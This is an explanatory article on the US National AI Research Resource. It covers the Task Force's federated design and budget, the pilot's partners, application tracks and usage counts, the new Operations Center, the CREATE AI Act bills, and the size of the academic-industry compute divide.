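# The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR): shared US computing power and data for AI researchers

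## What is NAIRR, and what did its planners propose?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States programme that gives researchers, teachers and students access to computing power, datasets, AI models and training. Federal agencies and companies contribute these resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds research across science and engineering, leads the programme. NAIRR has run as a pilot since January 2024. In September 2026, NSF funded an Operations Center to coordinate it, and the CREATE AI Act, now before Congress, would give NAIRR a basis in law. A task force created on Congress's orders published the plan for NAIRR in January 2023.

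Congress had by then defined NAIRR in the U.S. Code as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to "compute resources", AI-ready datasets stored alongside them, educational tools and user support. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

### Why researchers need shared machines

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple numerical units. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and adjusts the network's settings, called parameters, until the outputs improve. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so training them takes an enormous amount of repetitive arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they carry out thousands of operations at once. Researchers measure GPU use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. A machine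 with four GPUs supplies 96 GPU-hours a day.

Demand for compute quickly outgrew university budgets. William Crumpler described the trend in *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. The number of operations in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, compared with the sevenfold rise expected from Moore's law, the usual yardstick for progress in chips. Google spent about $1.5 million on compute to train a single chatbot, Meena.

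AI researchers need data as well as compute, and companies or government agencies hold most of the large datasets. Some researchers also need access to finished models because they want to study large models without training them. In its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked the planners to let researchers spend their NAIRR budget on models reached through an API, an interface that lets users query a model without receiving a copy of it. The final plan covered compute and data at length but mentioned models mostly in passing, as something that users or companies might share.

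### From a research cloud to a task force

The idea came from Stanford, where John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), began a campaign in 2019. They made the public case in March 2020, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They wanted a "National Research Cloud" that would give academics affordable computing and secure access to government data, and they asked for a government-led task force to set it up. The presidents and provosts of 22 universities had agreed to sign a joint letter in support.

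Representative Anna Eshoo and two colleagues introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* (U.S. Congress, 2020) that June. Within weeks, VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported support from industry, including AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon and Google could expect to sell services to such a programme, and Stanford could expect to use it. Stanford's white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource*, by Ho, King and colleagues (2021), disclosed that the university had lobbied for the bill and that HAI, its AI institute, received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI.

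The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, called for a task force of twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) launched the group in June 2021. Its members included Li and a vice president of Google Cloud. They held eleven public meetings and drew on two rounds of public comment, with 84 published responses in the first (OSTP and NSF, 2021) and 23 in the second (OSTP and NSF, 2022). Their final report was *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (NAIRR Task Force, 2023).

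### The design

The Task Force gave NAIRR four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity, and advance trustworthy AI. It meant these goals to be measurable and suggested measures such as the number of start-ups founded by NAIRR users, the share of AI researchers from underrepresented groups, the number of people who used NAIRR for training, and the number of papers and tools on AI ethics that came out of it. It also wanted evaluators to compare each figure with an estimate of what would have happened without NAIRR. Making that estimate is the hard part, because a team good enough to win computing time from NAIRR might have found it elsewhere.

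To reach these goals the Task Force proposed a federation. Supercomputing centres, national laboratories, universities, cloud companies and data repositories would go on running their own systems, and each would serve NAIRR as a "resource provider" under common rules. Four bodies would hold the federation together:

- A home agency would fund the core of the programme. The Task Force chose NSF for this, by a majority and not unanimously.
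- A Steering Committee of senior officials from the agencies involved in AI research would set strategy and select the providers.
- A Program Management Office inside the home agency, with eight to ten federal staff, would oversee the work.
- An independent Operating Entity, outside government, would run NAIRR from day to day. It would coordinate the machines without owning all of them.

The Task Force considered leaving everything to one agency. That would have made responsibility clear, but members feared the agency would put its own mission first and neglect researchers funded by other agencies. They instead modeled their plan on how the United States runs its large X-ray and neutron facilities, where one agency maintains the core and partners pay for the experimental stations around it. The plan's weak point is its funding. Congress would pay for the Operating Entity through NSF but for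 the computers through the budgets of several agencies, and any of these agencies could leave when the committee's membership came up for review every three years.

A college teacher who needed about $1,000 worth of computing for a class would fill in a short form, and staff would answer within two weeks. A research group with a larger project would submit a full proposal, including an estimate of the compute required, to a peer-review panel that met every quarter. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their own research grants. Successful applicants would receive an allocation, a fixed amount of a provider's resources, and use it through a single web portal, where they would log in once, choose a machine and a dataset, and submit jobs that drew down their credits. The Operating Entity would keep 5 to 10 percent of all resources in reserve for urgent needs such as a pandemic.

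The Task Force divided the system into two security zones. NAIRR-Open was for ordinary research and teaching, where ease of use matters most. NAIRR-Secure was for data that the law protects, such as medical records and confidential government statistics, and a specialised provider would run it as one or more closed computing environments. The safeguards followed a framework known as the Five Safes:

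- Safe projects: reviewers approve the research beforehand.
- Safe people: users sign security agreements and complete training, and staff monitor their access.
- Safe settings: a central platform enforces the security rules.
- Safe data: the data's custodians guard against leaks and against anyone working out whom a record describes.
- Safe outputs: staff check what leaves the system.

For example, a researcher might train a model on hospital records inside the secure zone and take the results out only after a check confirms that they don't identify any patients. The Task Force expected NAIRR to open with only public data because the legal work on sensitive data would take longer.

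### Capacity, capability and the timetable

In its chapter on resources, the NAIRR Task Force asked for computers that together could serve many users (capacity) and run a single very large job (capability).

It gave its capacity target in hours on "quad-GPU nodes", computers with four GPUs each. NAIRR was to open with 48 to 60 million node-hours, or 192 to 240 million GPU-hours. That would give 50,000 people 1,000 node-hours each. Alternatively, 25,000 people could get 1,000 node-hours each, and the rest could go to 40 teams a year, each working on a problem the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. Each team would then get roughly 625,000 node-hours.

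Whether a team could use such an allocation depends on where the nodes are. Using 625,000 node-hours would take 26 days on one machine with 1,000 nodes, but about 17 months on a cluster of 50. Twenty such clusters in different cities cannot easily replace the big machine, because GPUs that train one model together must constantly exchange results over very fast links. A federation can therefore have ample total computing power but no single machine large enough to train a large model in a reasonable time.

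The Task Force saw this and asked for at least one supercomputer able to train models with 1 trillion parameters, which the agencies could get by adapting an existing machine or buying a new one. The target was ambitious but feasible, since Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had both announced larger models in 2021. However, a parameter count is only a rough guide to how large a machine to order because, as the Task Force noted, the cost of training also depends on the amount of data, the model's architecture and the number of training runs.

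The Task Force planned for NAIRR to grow in four phases. In the first year, Congress would pass an authorization to establish the programme and an appropriation to fund it, and the agencies would choose the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, write its policies, build the portal and connect the first providers. It would open NAIRR to users within nine months of its appointment, no later than 21 months after the start. Steady operation would follow by the fourth year. Since researchers would otherwise wait almost two years for access, the Task Force added a pilot option, under which agencies could put extra money into existing machines and offer time on them immediately, then wind the pilot down once the full system opened. The government took up this option in 2024, without the authorization that was supposed to come first.

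### The budget

Most of the budget would go to new resources. The agencies would buy $750 million of them every two years and keep each batch in service for six years. Three batches in six years come to $2.25 billion, and the rest of the budget would pay for coordination and evaluation.

| Item | Rate | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $750 million every two years | $2.25 billion |
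| Operating Entity | $70 million in the first year, then $60 million a year | $370 million |
| External evaluation | $5 million a year | $30 million |
| Total | | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force estimated the total cost at about $2.6 billion in 2022 dollars, and the Operating Entity's running cost at $55 million to $65 million a year. The draft bill at the back of its report would have authorized $440 million a year for six years, a total of $2.64 billion.

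The planners staggered the purchases because AI hardware goes out of date fast. If the agencies bought everything at the start, all users would be on six-year-old chips by the end of the period, and every machine would then have to be replaced at once. Buying every second year keeps about a third of the system less than two years old, and the other two thirds keep running while the newest part arrives. The agencies can also use each round to try new kinds of chip and drop providers that have done badly. The $2.6 billion covers the first six years, and keeping NAIRR current would cost another $750 million every two years after that.

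Some of the Task Force's numbers and dates don't fit together well. It based its estimate on one agency's experience between 2016 and 2021, when meeting all demand would have taken about $53 million of advanced computing for every 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people, but the Task Force described 150,000 researchers getting 1,000 node-hours each once NAIRR reached full size. Falling GPU prices, which the estimate left out, might close part of the gap. The Task Force also promised full capacity, three times the opening amount, near the end of the second year, but the third round of purchases would not begin until four years after the first.

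### The case for a federation, and its price

A federation can build on existing resources. The country already had supercomputing centres with trained staff, and NSF and the National Institutes of Health ran programmes through which scientists bought commercial cloud services. The Task Force wanted at least 18 providers in the long run, with a mix of designs, so that users could choose hardware that suited their work and move elsewhere when a system was retired.

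Having several kinds of supplier also eased the argument over whether the government should build or rent computing power. Ho and colleagues wrote that owning the hardware is cheaper when demand is close to continuous, as it would be here, but that renting from cloud companies is faster to set up and uses software AI researchers already know. They recommended subsidising cloud services at once while testing publicly owned machines for the long run. Stanford HAI's *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force’s Interim Report* (2022) repeated the advice. Business groups also liked the mixed approach. According to FedScoop, IBM called a "federated, hybrid cloud approach" the best way to widen access, though IBM sells cloud services, so its support is weak evidence about cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) supported a federated system that included the cloud.

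Federation makes more work for the Operating Entity, because systems that different institutions built for different purposes need a common login, common accounting, a standard software environment and a way to move files between them. The Task Force budgeted $15 million for the portal and integration in the first year and $10 million a year after that. It warned that each AI testbed, a controlled environment for trying out AI systems, would probably need its own connection.

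The larger drawback is a limit on how powerful any one machine could be. To keep the providers diverse, the Task Force capped each award at $200 million over six years, with about $90 million for buying equipment and the rest for running it, and asked for at least six awards in every round. The agencies therefore couldn't spend a round's full $750 million on one machine. Unless they made an exception, the trillion-parameter supercomputer would have had to cost about $90 million or less, or come from an agency that already owned one.

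## What has the pilot delivered, and what would the CREATE AI Act make permanent?

The NAIRR pilot began with a presidential order because Congress had not passed the law that the Task Force wanted first. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF launched it on 24 January 2024. The initial partners were ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the pilot continued because NSF already had the legal power to fund research computing. In July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan also backed NAIRR and recommended a lean operation to run it long term.

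### Who contributes what

The pilot runs mostly on computing time that NSF and other agencies lend on machines they already pay for, and on services that private partners donate. By March 2026 the partnership had 14 federal agencies, including NSF, and 28 private contributors. NSF lists what each has pledged, and the pledges vary greatly in size.

| Partner | Pledge |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud |
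| Microsoft | $20 million in credits on its Azure cloud, plus access to models |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in tools for linking private health records, and staff time |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud computing for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model credits and accounts |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a model for science |
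| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers on climate projects |

According to NSF, the cloud company Voltage Park gave its hours on NVIDIA's H100 chip. A million GPU-hours would keep about 114 GPUs busy for a year. The dollar figures are harder to interpret, because a company sets the price of its own cloud credits. Pledges can also go unused. Antypas (2025), who directed the NSF office that oversees the pilot, reported after the first year that 80 percent of partner resources were in use (*Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*). At the end of March 2025, 266 projects had agency resources, 172 had industry resources, and some had both.

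Besides the supercomputer time that agencies contribute, NASA, the weather agency NOAA and the Department of Agriculture provide datasets, and the Department of Energy gives access to AI testbeds. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, a trial of the protected zone that the Task Force wanted for sensitive data.

### From application to computing time

A researcher who wants a substantial amount of computing submits a proposal of up to three pages that justifies the amount. According to the 2024 version of NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a team that applied by the 15th of a month could usually expect a decision by the end of the next month. Applicants could name a machine or leave the choice to the reviewers, and requests had no upper limit. If a good proposal needed more than the chosen machine could supply, staff moved it to another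 machine and met as much of the need as they could.

In an early round, reviewers considered the feasibility of the method, the team's experience and its need for advanced computing, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. They also expected projects to finish within six months. A successful team receives an allocation on one provider's system, where that provider's privacy and security rules apply.

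The pilot is open to US-based researchers and teachers at universities, nonprofits and public agencies, and to small companies with federal grants. It supplies resources but does not pay for the research itself, so applicants need money for salaries from elsewhere, which favours groups that already have a grant.

Besides full research projects, the pilot offers four other ways in:

- Start-Up projects are small, quick allocations for teams that want to get going. A Cornell team used one for KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can untie and tie knots.
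- Classroom allocations give teachers computing for a course.
- Sandbox projects, which opened on 20 January 2026, provide isolated environments for experiments. NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities* describes them as open to anyone interested in exploring AI.
- Deep Partnerships, which began in August 2025, pair a research team with a company or nonprofit for longer joint work.

In a Deep Partnership, researchers get expert help as well as credits, but the partner usually picks the subject. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships*. IBM, Red Hat and the Mass Open Cloud, a shared academic cloud, ran another call for submissions, which Red Hat Research's *Submissions open for IBM-AI Alliance National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot Projects* (2025) advertised as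 a way to promote open-source AI.

The new tracks partly addressed complaints about the first year. OpenMined, a nonprofit partner that builds privacy software, wrote in *Two Years In* that reviews had run late and that it had little chance to talk to applicants before a decision. It considered both new tracks a clear improvement.

### What the counts show

NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024. Later totals come from OpenMined's *One Year In*, Antypas's slides and several NSF documents, including *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) and *NAIRR at 2 years*. The two most recent totals date from September 2026. One is from NSF, and the other is from the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

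| Date | Cumulative count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 projects | NSF |
| February 2025 | Over 250 research projects and 22 classroom awards | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| Mid-2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators | NSF |
| March 2026 | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

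The two September figures probably don't conflict, since the higher one includes educators. The programme has clearly grown and now reaches all 50 states. But a project can be anything from a student's first experiment to a large training run, so the number of projects is a poor measure of the computing delivered.

Demand in the first year was high. OpenMined reported requests for nearly 100 million GPU-hours, equal to about 11,400 GPUs running all year. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial resources had computing power equal to about 5,000 H100 GPUs. Running all year for NAIRR alone, they would have supplied about 44 million H100-hours, but most of the machines were not available all year, and many were already near capacity with other research.

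Requests therefore probably exceeded what the pilot could grant, but the size of the gap depends on which GPU applicants meant. NSF's slides count allocations in hours on the A100, an older chip less than half as fast as the H100. In A100-hours, CSET's estimate is a little over 100 million a year, about as much as applicants requested, but it includes time when the machines were busy with other work. Requests are also an imperfect measure of need, because computing time was free and uncapped, so applicants had little reason to ask for less than they could justify.

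The number of computing hours granted would better measure what the pilot has delivered, but NSF's progress announcements give totals for projects and people instead. Antypas's figures of more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects suggest that most applicants got something, though some requests may still have been under review. The figures don't include how much computing the applicants received.

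The counts also don't measure what difference NAIRR made. One agricultural team used it to train a model that identifies pests and plant diseases from a dataset of 134 million captioned images. NSF writes that for many teams such work would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible". That may be true, but testing it would require comparing them with similar teams whose applications were rejected, or at least a record of what else the successful teams could have used.

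NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) scheduled an evaluation for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. Evaluators would study either the pilot's lessons or its early outcomes, in only one of three areas: trustworthy AI, human health, or environment and infrastructure. They might use interviews, documents and descriptive statistics, none of which provides a comparison group. Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting Final Report* (2026) is a conference report and does not replace that evaluation. When NSF announced the Operations Center in September 2026, it supported its claim of success with counts of projects and partners and cited no evaluation.

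### The Operations Center

NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The Operations Center's main job is to turn separately funded pilot teams into one organisation. It will build a single portal, coordinate the resource providers, connect datasets and models to the computing, train users and set up an elected forum for their feedback.

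NSF's terms also require the center to replace the pilot's website within 12 months and submit a plan for taking over allocations and user support. It should complete the handover by month 24, when NSF will review its performance. If the review and later work go well, NSF may renew the award for another five years.

The center is not allowed to spend its award on the computers that researchers use or to run the competitions to select resource providers. It can make existing resources easier to find and use, but it can't relieve a shortage of GPUs.

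Its budget of $7 million a year is about an eighth of what the Task Force planned for the Operating Entity. The jobs differ, since the Operating Entity would have served a much larger system and the existing pilot teams will keep their separate funding at first. Even so, $7 million is less than the Task Force set aside each year for the portal and technical integration alone. San Diego and Texas can save money by reusing their existing software, and the Texas center plans to build the new portal on tools it already has. The 24-month review should make it clearer whether these savings make up for the smaller budget.

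### Money around NAIRR

Two other NSF programmes from 2026 support the same effort. In July, NSF awarded $83 million for data systems. One project, led by the Morgridge Institute in Wisconsin, will link data repositories with computing sites, including NAIRR. Another will expand the National Data Platform at UC San Diego, which also hosts the Operations Center.

The second programme will create state and regional hubs. NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers about $100 million for ten five-year awards of $4 million to $12 million each. A hub is a consortium of universities, usually with companies, foundations and state governments. NSF will pay for each hub's coordination, technical staff and teaching, but the consortium must raise all the money for computing.

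Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in NSF's announcement that regional partners could together reach a scale beyond any single federal programme. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell say they intend to help. The approach could draw in new money, but regions without wealthy universities or donors will find it hardest to raise their share. Those regions may also need the computing most. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026.

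New federal spending on the hubs and the Operations Center could reach $135 million, but none of it may buy computing for researchers. The Task Force had wanted about 85 percent of NAIRR's budget to go to resource providers.

NAIRR's annual cost is hard to isolate because the pilot shares so much with other programmes. Antypas reported that NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure invested about $245 million in 440 awards in fiscal year 2024, but that covers its supercomputers, networks, software and training for all of science. NSF is also paying for a new computing facility led by the Texas center, at a total of about $457 million, but that is a separate project. The company pledges to NAIRR come as services rather than cash.

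### The CREATE AI Act

Members of both parties introduced the first CREATE AI Act in July 2023. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced it in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. Four senators, two from each party, introduced a shorter version, S. 4441, in April 2026.

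Both bills direct NSF to establish NAIRR but organise it differently. As introduced, the House bill (H.R. 2385) stays close to the Task Force's design, with a Steering Subcommittee of federal officials and an independent Operating Entity. It also lets the programme accept donations from companies and agencies, a clause that OpenMined linked to tight federal budgets.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) puts a Program Management Office inside NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure and lets that office delegate work to one or more outside organisations after an open competition. It does not require an Operating Entity, but the Operations Center that NSF has already built could do the delegated work. The bill also has no steering body, so other agencies would not get the formal say over strategy that the Task Force wanted to give them, even though NAIRR depends on their machines and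 data.

The Senate bill's main provisions are as follows:

- **Duties.** NSF would have one year to establish NAIRR, which must offer computing, data, software, models, testbeds and educational resources. It would publish a progress report every year.
- **Eligible users.** Researchers, teachers and students based in the United States could apply through a university, nonprofit, government body or federally funded research centre. So could those at small businesses that have received federal funding. NSF and the White House science office could together admit other organisations.
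- **Excluded users.** The bill bars anyone who works for, or acts on behalf of, a government on a list in US defence law, which covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The test is whom a person works for, so it does not bar those countries' citizens as such.
- **Fees.** The office could charge for access and keep the income, but it would have to offer a free tier. Prices could differ between types of user.
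- **Open source.** The office would encourage users to release software they develop with NAIRR as open source. The bill does not require them to.
- **Research security.** NAIRR would follow a 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting federally funded research from foreign interference, and a named official would oversee compliance.

The bill authorizes no sum, and the fee clause could matter a great deal if Congress provides little money. Fees charged to companies might pay for more free computing for students, but the free tier could also shrink, because its size would depend on "available funds".

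The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. It first replaced the text with Obernolte's version, which it described as making "conforming and technical changes", and added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together. House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the technology industry group ITI among the bill's supporters. LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no further action by early September. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the House to take up the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse.

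NAIRR could also become law as part of a larger bill, as the Task Force did through the defence bill. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists one section that establishes NAIRR and another that brings it into a national programme for testing AI systems. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, which is far more divisive. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass the House. In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that Congress had stalled on AI legislation generally, so NAIRR's broad support does not guarantee it a vote.

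### What a law would change

NSF runs NAIRR by choice and could shrink or close it without asking Congress. The CREATE AI Act would make running it a legal duty, which would give universities and companies more reason to plan around it. The annual report would let Congress review what the programme has achieved. The Senate bill would also define who may use NAIRR and let it charge fees.

Under the CREATE AI Act, Congress would still have to appropriate money for the NAIRR each year, and private partners could still leave when their pledges expired. The Senate bill sets no minimum amount of computing, so NSF could comply by running a programme no larger than today's pilot.

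## How large is the compute divide, and can NAIRR narrow it?

The compute divide is the gap between the computing power available to academic researchers and what the leading AI companies have. It is far too wide for NAIRR to close, but NAIRR can still make a large difference to a single university team, because most teams start with only a handful of GPUs.

### Models, chips and money

Companies now build almost all of the best-known AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6 percent), universities produced one, and the two worked together on five. The list comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose staff pick models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. It therefore doesn't cover every model, and it leaves out academic work that doesn't produce a new one, such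 as a study of why existing models fail.

Chips are a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The margins of error are wide, and OpenAI's figure could be from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

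CSET estimated the pilot's initial resources at 5,000 H100s. By that estimate, OpenAI had about 20 times as much compute when the pilot opened, and two years later it had about 350 times the pilot's initial compute. The current ratio is probably lower because the pilot has gained partners since 2024. OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers, but its research compute alone was still more than 170 times what the pilot began with.

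The gap in spending is just as wide. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, the four companies together would spend the $2.6 billion planned for NAIRR's first six years in about a day and a half.

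That comparison exaggerates the gap in research, because capital spending also pays for warehouses and for data centres that serve customers. A fairer comparison is with one company's spending on compute for research and training. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on this in 2025. The Task Force's budget for resource providers, which Congress has not funded, averages $375 million a year, or about 4 percent of that amount.

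### What academics have to work with

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of these researchers have no budget for cloud computing, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study by computer scientists at Brown University. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites both figures.

The Brown team surveyed 50 researchers, about 60 percent of them PhD students, at 35 institutions around the world in April 2024. It recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. The sample is small, and people who felt short of GPUs may have been more likely to respond. It is also international, so it gives only a rough idea of conditions at American universities.

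A researcher with no cloud budget may still have a good campus cluster, so the 85 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds. Most universities buy their own machines because owning is cheaper. A server with eight A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Other answers are better evidence of a shortage. Two thirds of respondents rated their cluster three out of five or lower. Forty-one percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, which rules out training large models no matter how many GPUs the university owns. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU.

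Access to compute also differed greatly between institutions. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four consumer GPUs.

### What one allocation can train

In a June 2026 post about NAIRR, NVIDIA described giving researchers at least four of its DGX nodes for at least a month. A DGX node is a server that normally holds eight GPUs. Three steps show how large a language model such an allocation could train:

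1. **GPU-hours.** Four nodes with eight GPUs each, running for 30 days, supply 4 × 8 × 24 × 30 = 23,040 GPU-hours.
2. **Arithmetic.** A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that, the month yields about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.
3. **Model size.** As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore train on 3.3 × 10²² ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) tokens, or about 790 billion.

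The result depends on the chip, which NVIDIA does not name in its post. With A100s, which are about a third as fast, the figure would fall to roughly 250 billion tokens. The 40 percent assumption looks reasonable. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that one machine with eight H100s would need 32 days to reproduce Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on about 300 billion tokens. That implies the chips would run at about 56 percent of peak speed, and spreading the work over four machines would lower that percentage somewhat. The example also assumes that the team gets everything right the first time and uses no computing time for trial runs.

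Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several hundred models, which puts the example in context.

| Training run | Purpose | FLOP | Multiple of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Predicting protein structures | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 0.09 |
| FGN (2025) | Weather forecasting | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 0.3 |
| Four DGX nodes for a month | Worked example | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 |
| Llama 2-7B (2023) | Language | 8.4 × 10²² | 2.5 |
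| GPT-3 (2020) | Language | 3.1 × 10²³ | 9 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Language and images | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 15,000 |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run known to Epoch AI. The four nodes would need more than 1,200 years to match it. Newer models may have used more compute, but their developers publish little about them. When a company discloses too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores, so such figures are rough. They also cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

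The divide is much narrower in the sciences. A month on four nodes would cover the final training run of either AlphaFold 2 or FGN, both from Google DeepMind. NAIRR teams already do such work. A University of Michigan group built MIST, a family of chemistry models, with a 40-GPU cluster from NAIRR and another 200,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Researchers can therefore compete with leading companies at modeling molecules or storms, but not at building chatbots.

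The Task Force's full plan would have put many more teams in that position. The equipment share of its budget comes to roughly $1 billion over six years. Khandelwal and colleagues priced a machine with eight H100s at $250,000 in 2024. At that price, ignoring the cost of networking, $1 billion would buy about 4,000 machines, with 32,000 chips in total. OpenAI had more than 50 times as much compute at the end of 2025. But 1,000 university teams could each use four of the machines at the same time, giving each team eight times as many GPUs as the typical researcher in the Brown survey.

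### Is compute the main constraint?

Those who worry most about the divide think it deprives science of independent scrutiny, talent and freedom to choose topics. Besiroglu and colleagues made this case in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), which found that the academic share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023.

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images with text. Researchers at first credited its success to the way it learned, by matching pictures with their captions. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, controlled experiments later showed that this method explained less of the success than researchers had thought. They argue that the field had settled on one approach too early, before anyone had run these experiments, and that universities are the natural place for such checks. But these checks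 require training several versions of a model, which few academic groups can afford.

The evidence that compute draws talent to industry is weaker. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, report that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41 percent in 2011 to 71 percent in 2022. Compute may be part of the attraction, but so are salaries, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

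*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises a workshop NSF held in May 2024. Researchers there described academics who had resigned themselves to whatever topics their own machines could support.

Others argue that universities lack other things more than compute. CSET's 2023 survey of AI researchers found that people and data often held projects back more than compute did. The NSF workshop offers some support for this view. Most academic AI projects discussed there needed a small or medium amount of computing. Graduate students spent their time repairing machines and updating software, work that companies give to engineers. Many researchers avoided the free national supercomputers because learning to use them took too long and the queues didn't fit AI conference deadlines.

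Technical skill can also substitute for hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues needed 41 days to train a 1-billion-parameter model on four A100 GPUs with default settings, but only 18 days with the best combination of standard software techniques. Across the models they tested, good settings made training 4.3 times faster on average, so a team without that knowledge would need about four times as many GPUs to keep up.

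Surveys probably understate the importance of compute, however, because their questions are about the work researchers already do. Someone who gave up on large models years ago and now studies small ones may well name staff as the main limit. In the Brown survey, 70 to 80 percent of respondents used GPUs for lighter tasks, such as running models or adapting existing ones, while 17 percent trained language or vision models of under 1 billion parameters from scratch. Most said they would run experiments that need more compute if they had the hardware. That answer is also biased, because respondents could say they wanted more GPUs without giving anything up. A better test would be to give some teams extra compute and similar teams extra staff, then compare their results.

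The shortage of people matters for NAIRR because more GPU-hours will not help a group that cannot hire anyone to use them. The grants that pay NAIRR users' salaries have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF made about 20 percent fewer new awards in fiscal year 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent.

### Dependence on the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that a public resource built on company contributions strengthens those companies. Researchers who receive free credits write code for the provider's systems and train students on its tools, so it is easier to stay than to leave when the credits run out.

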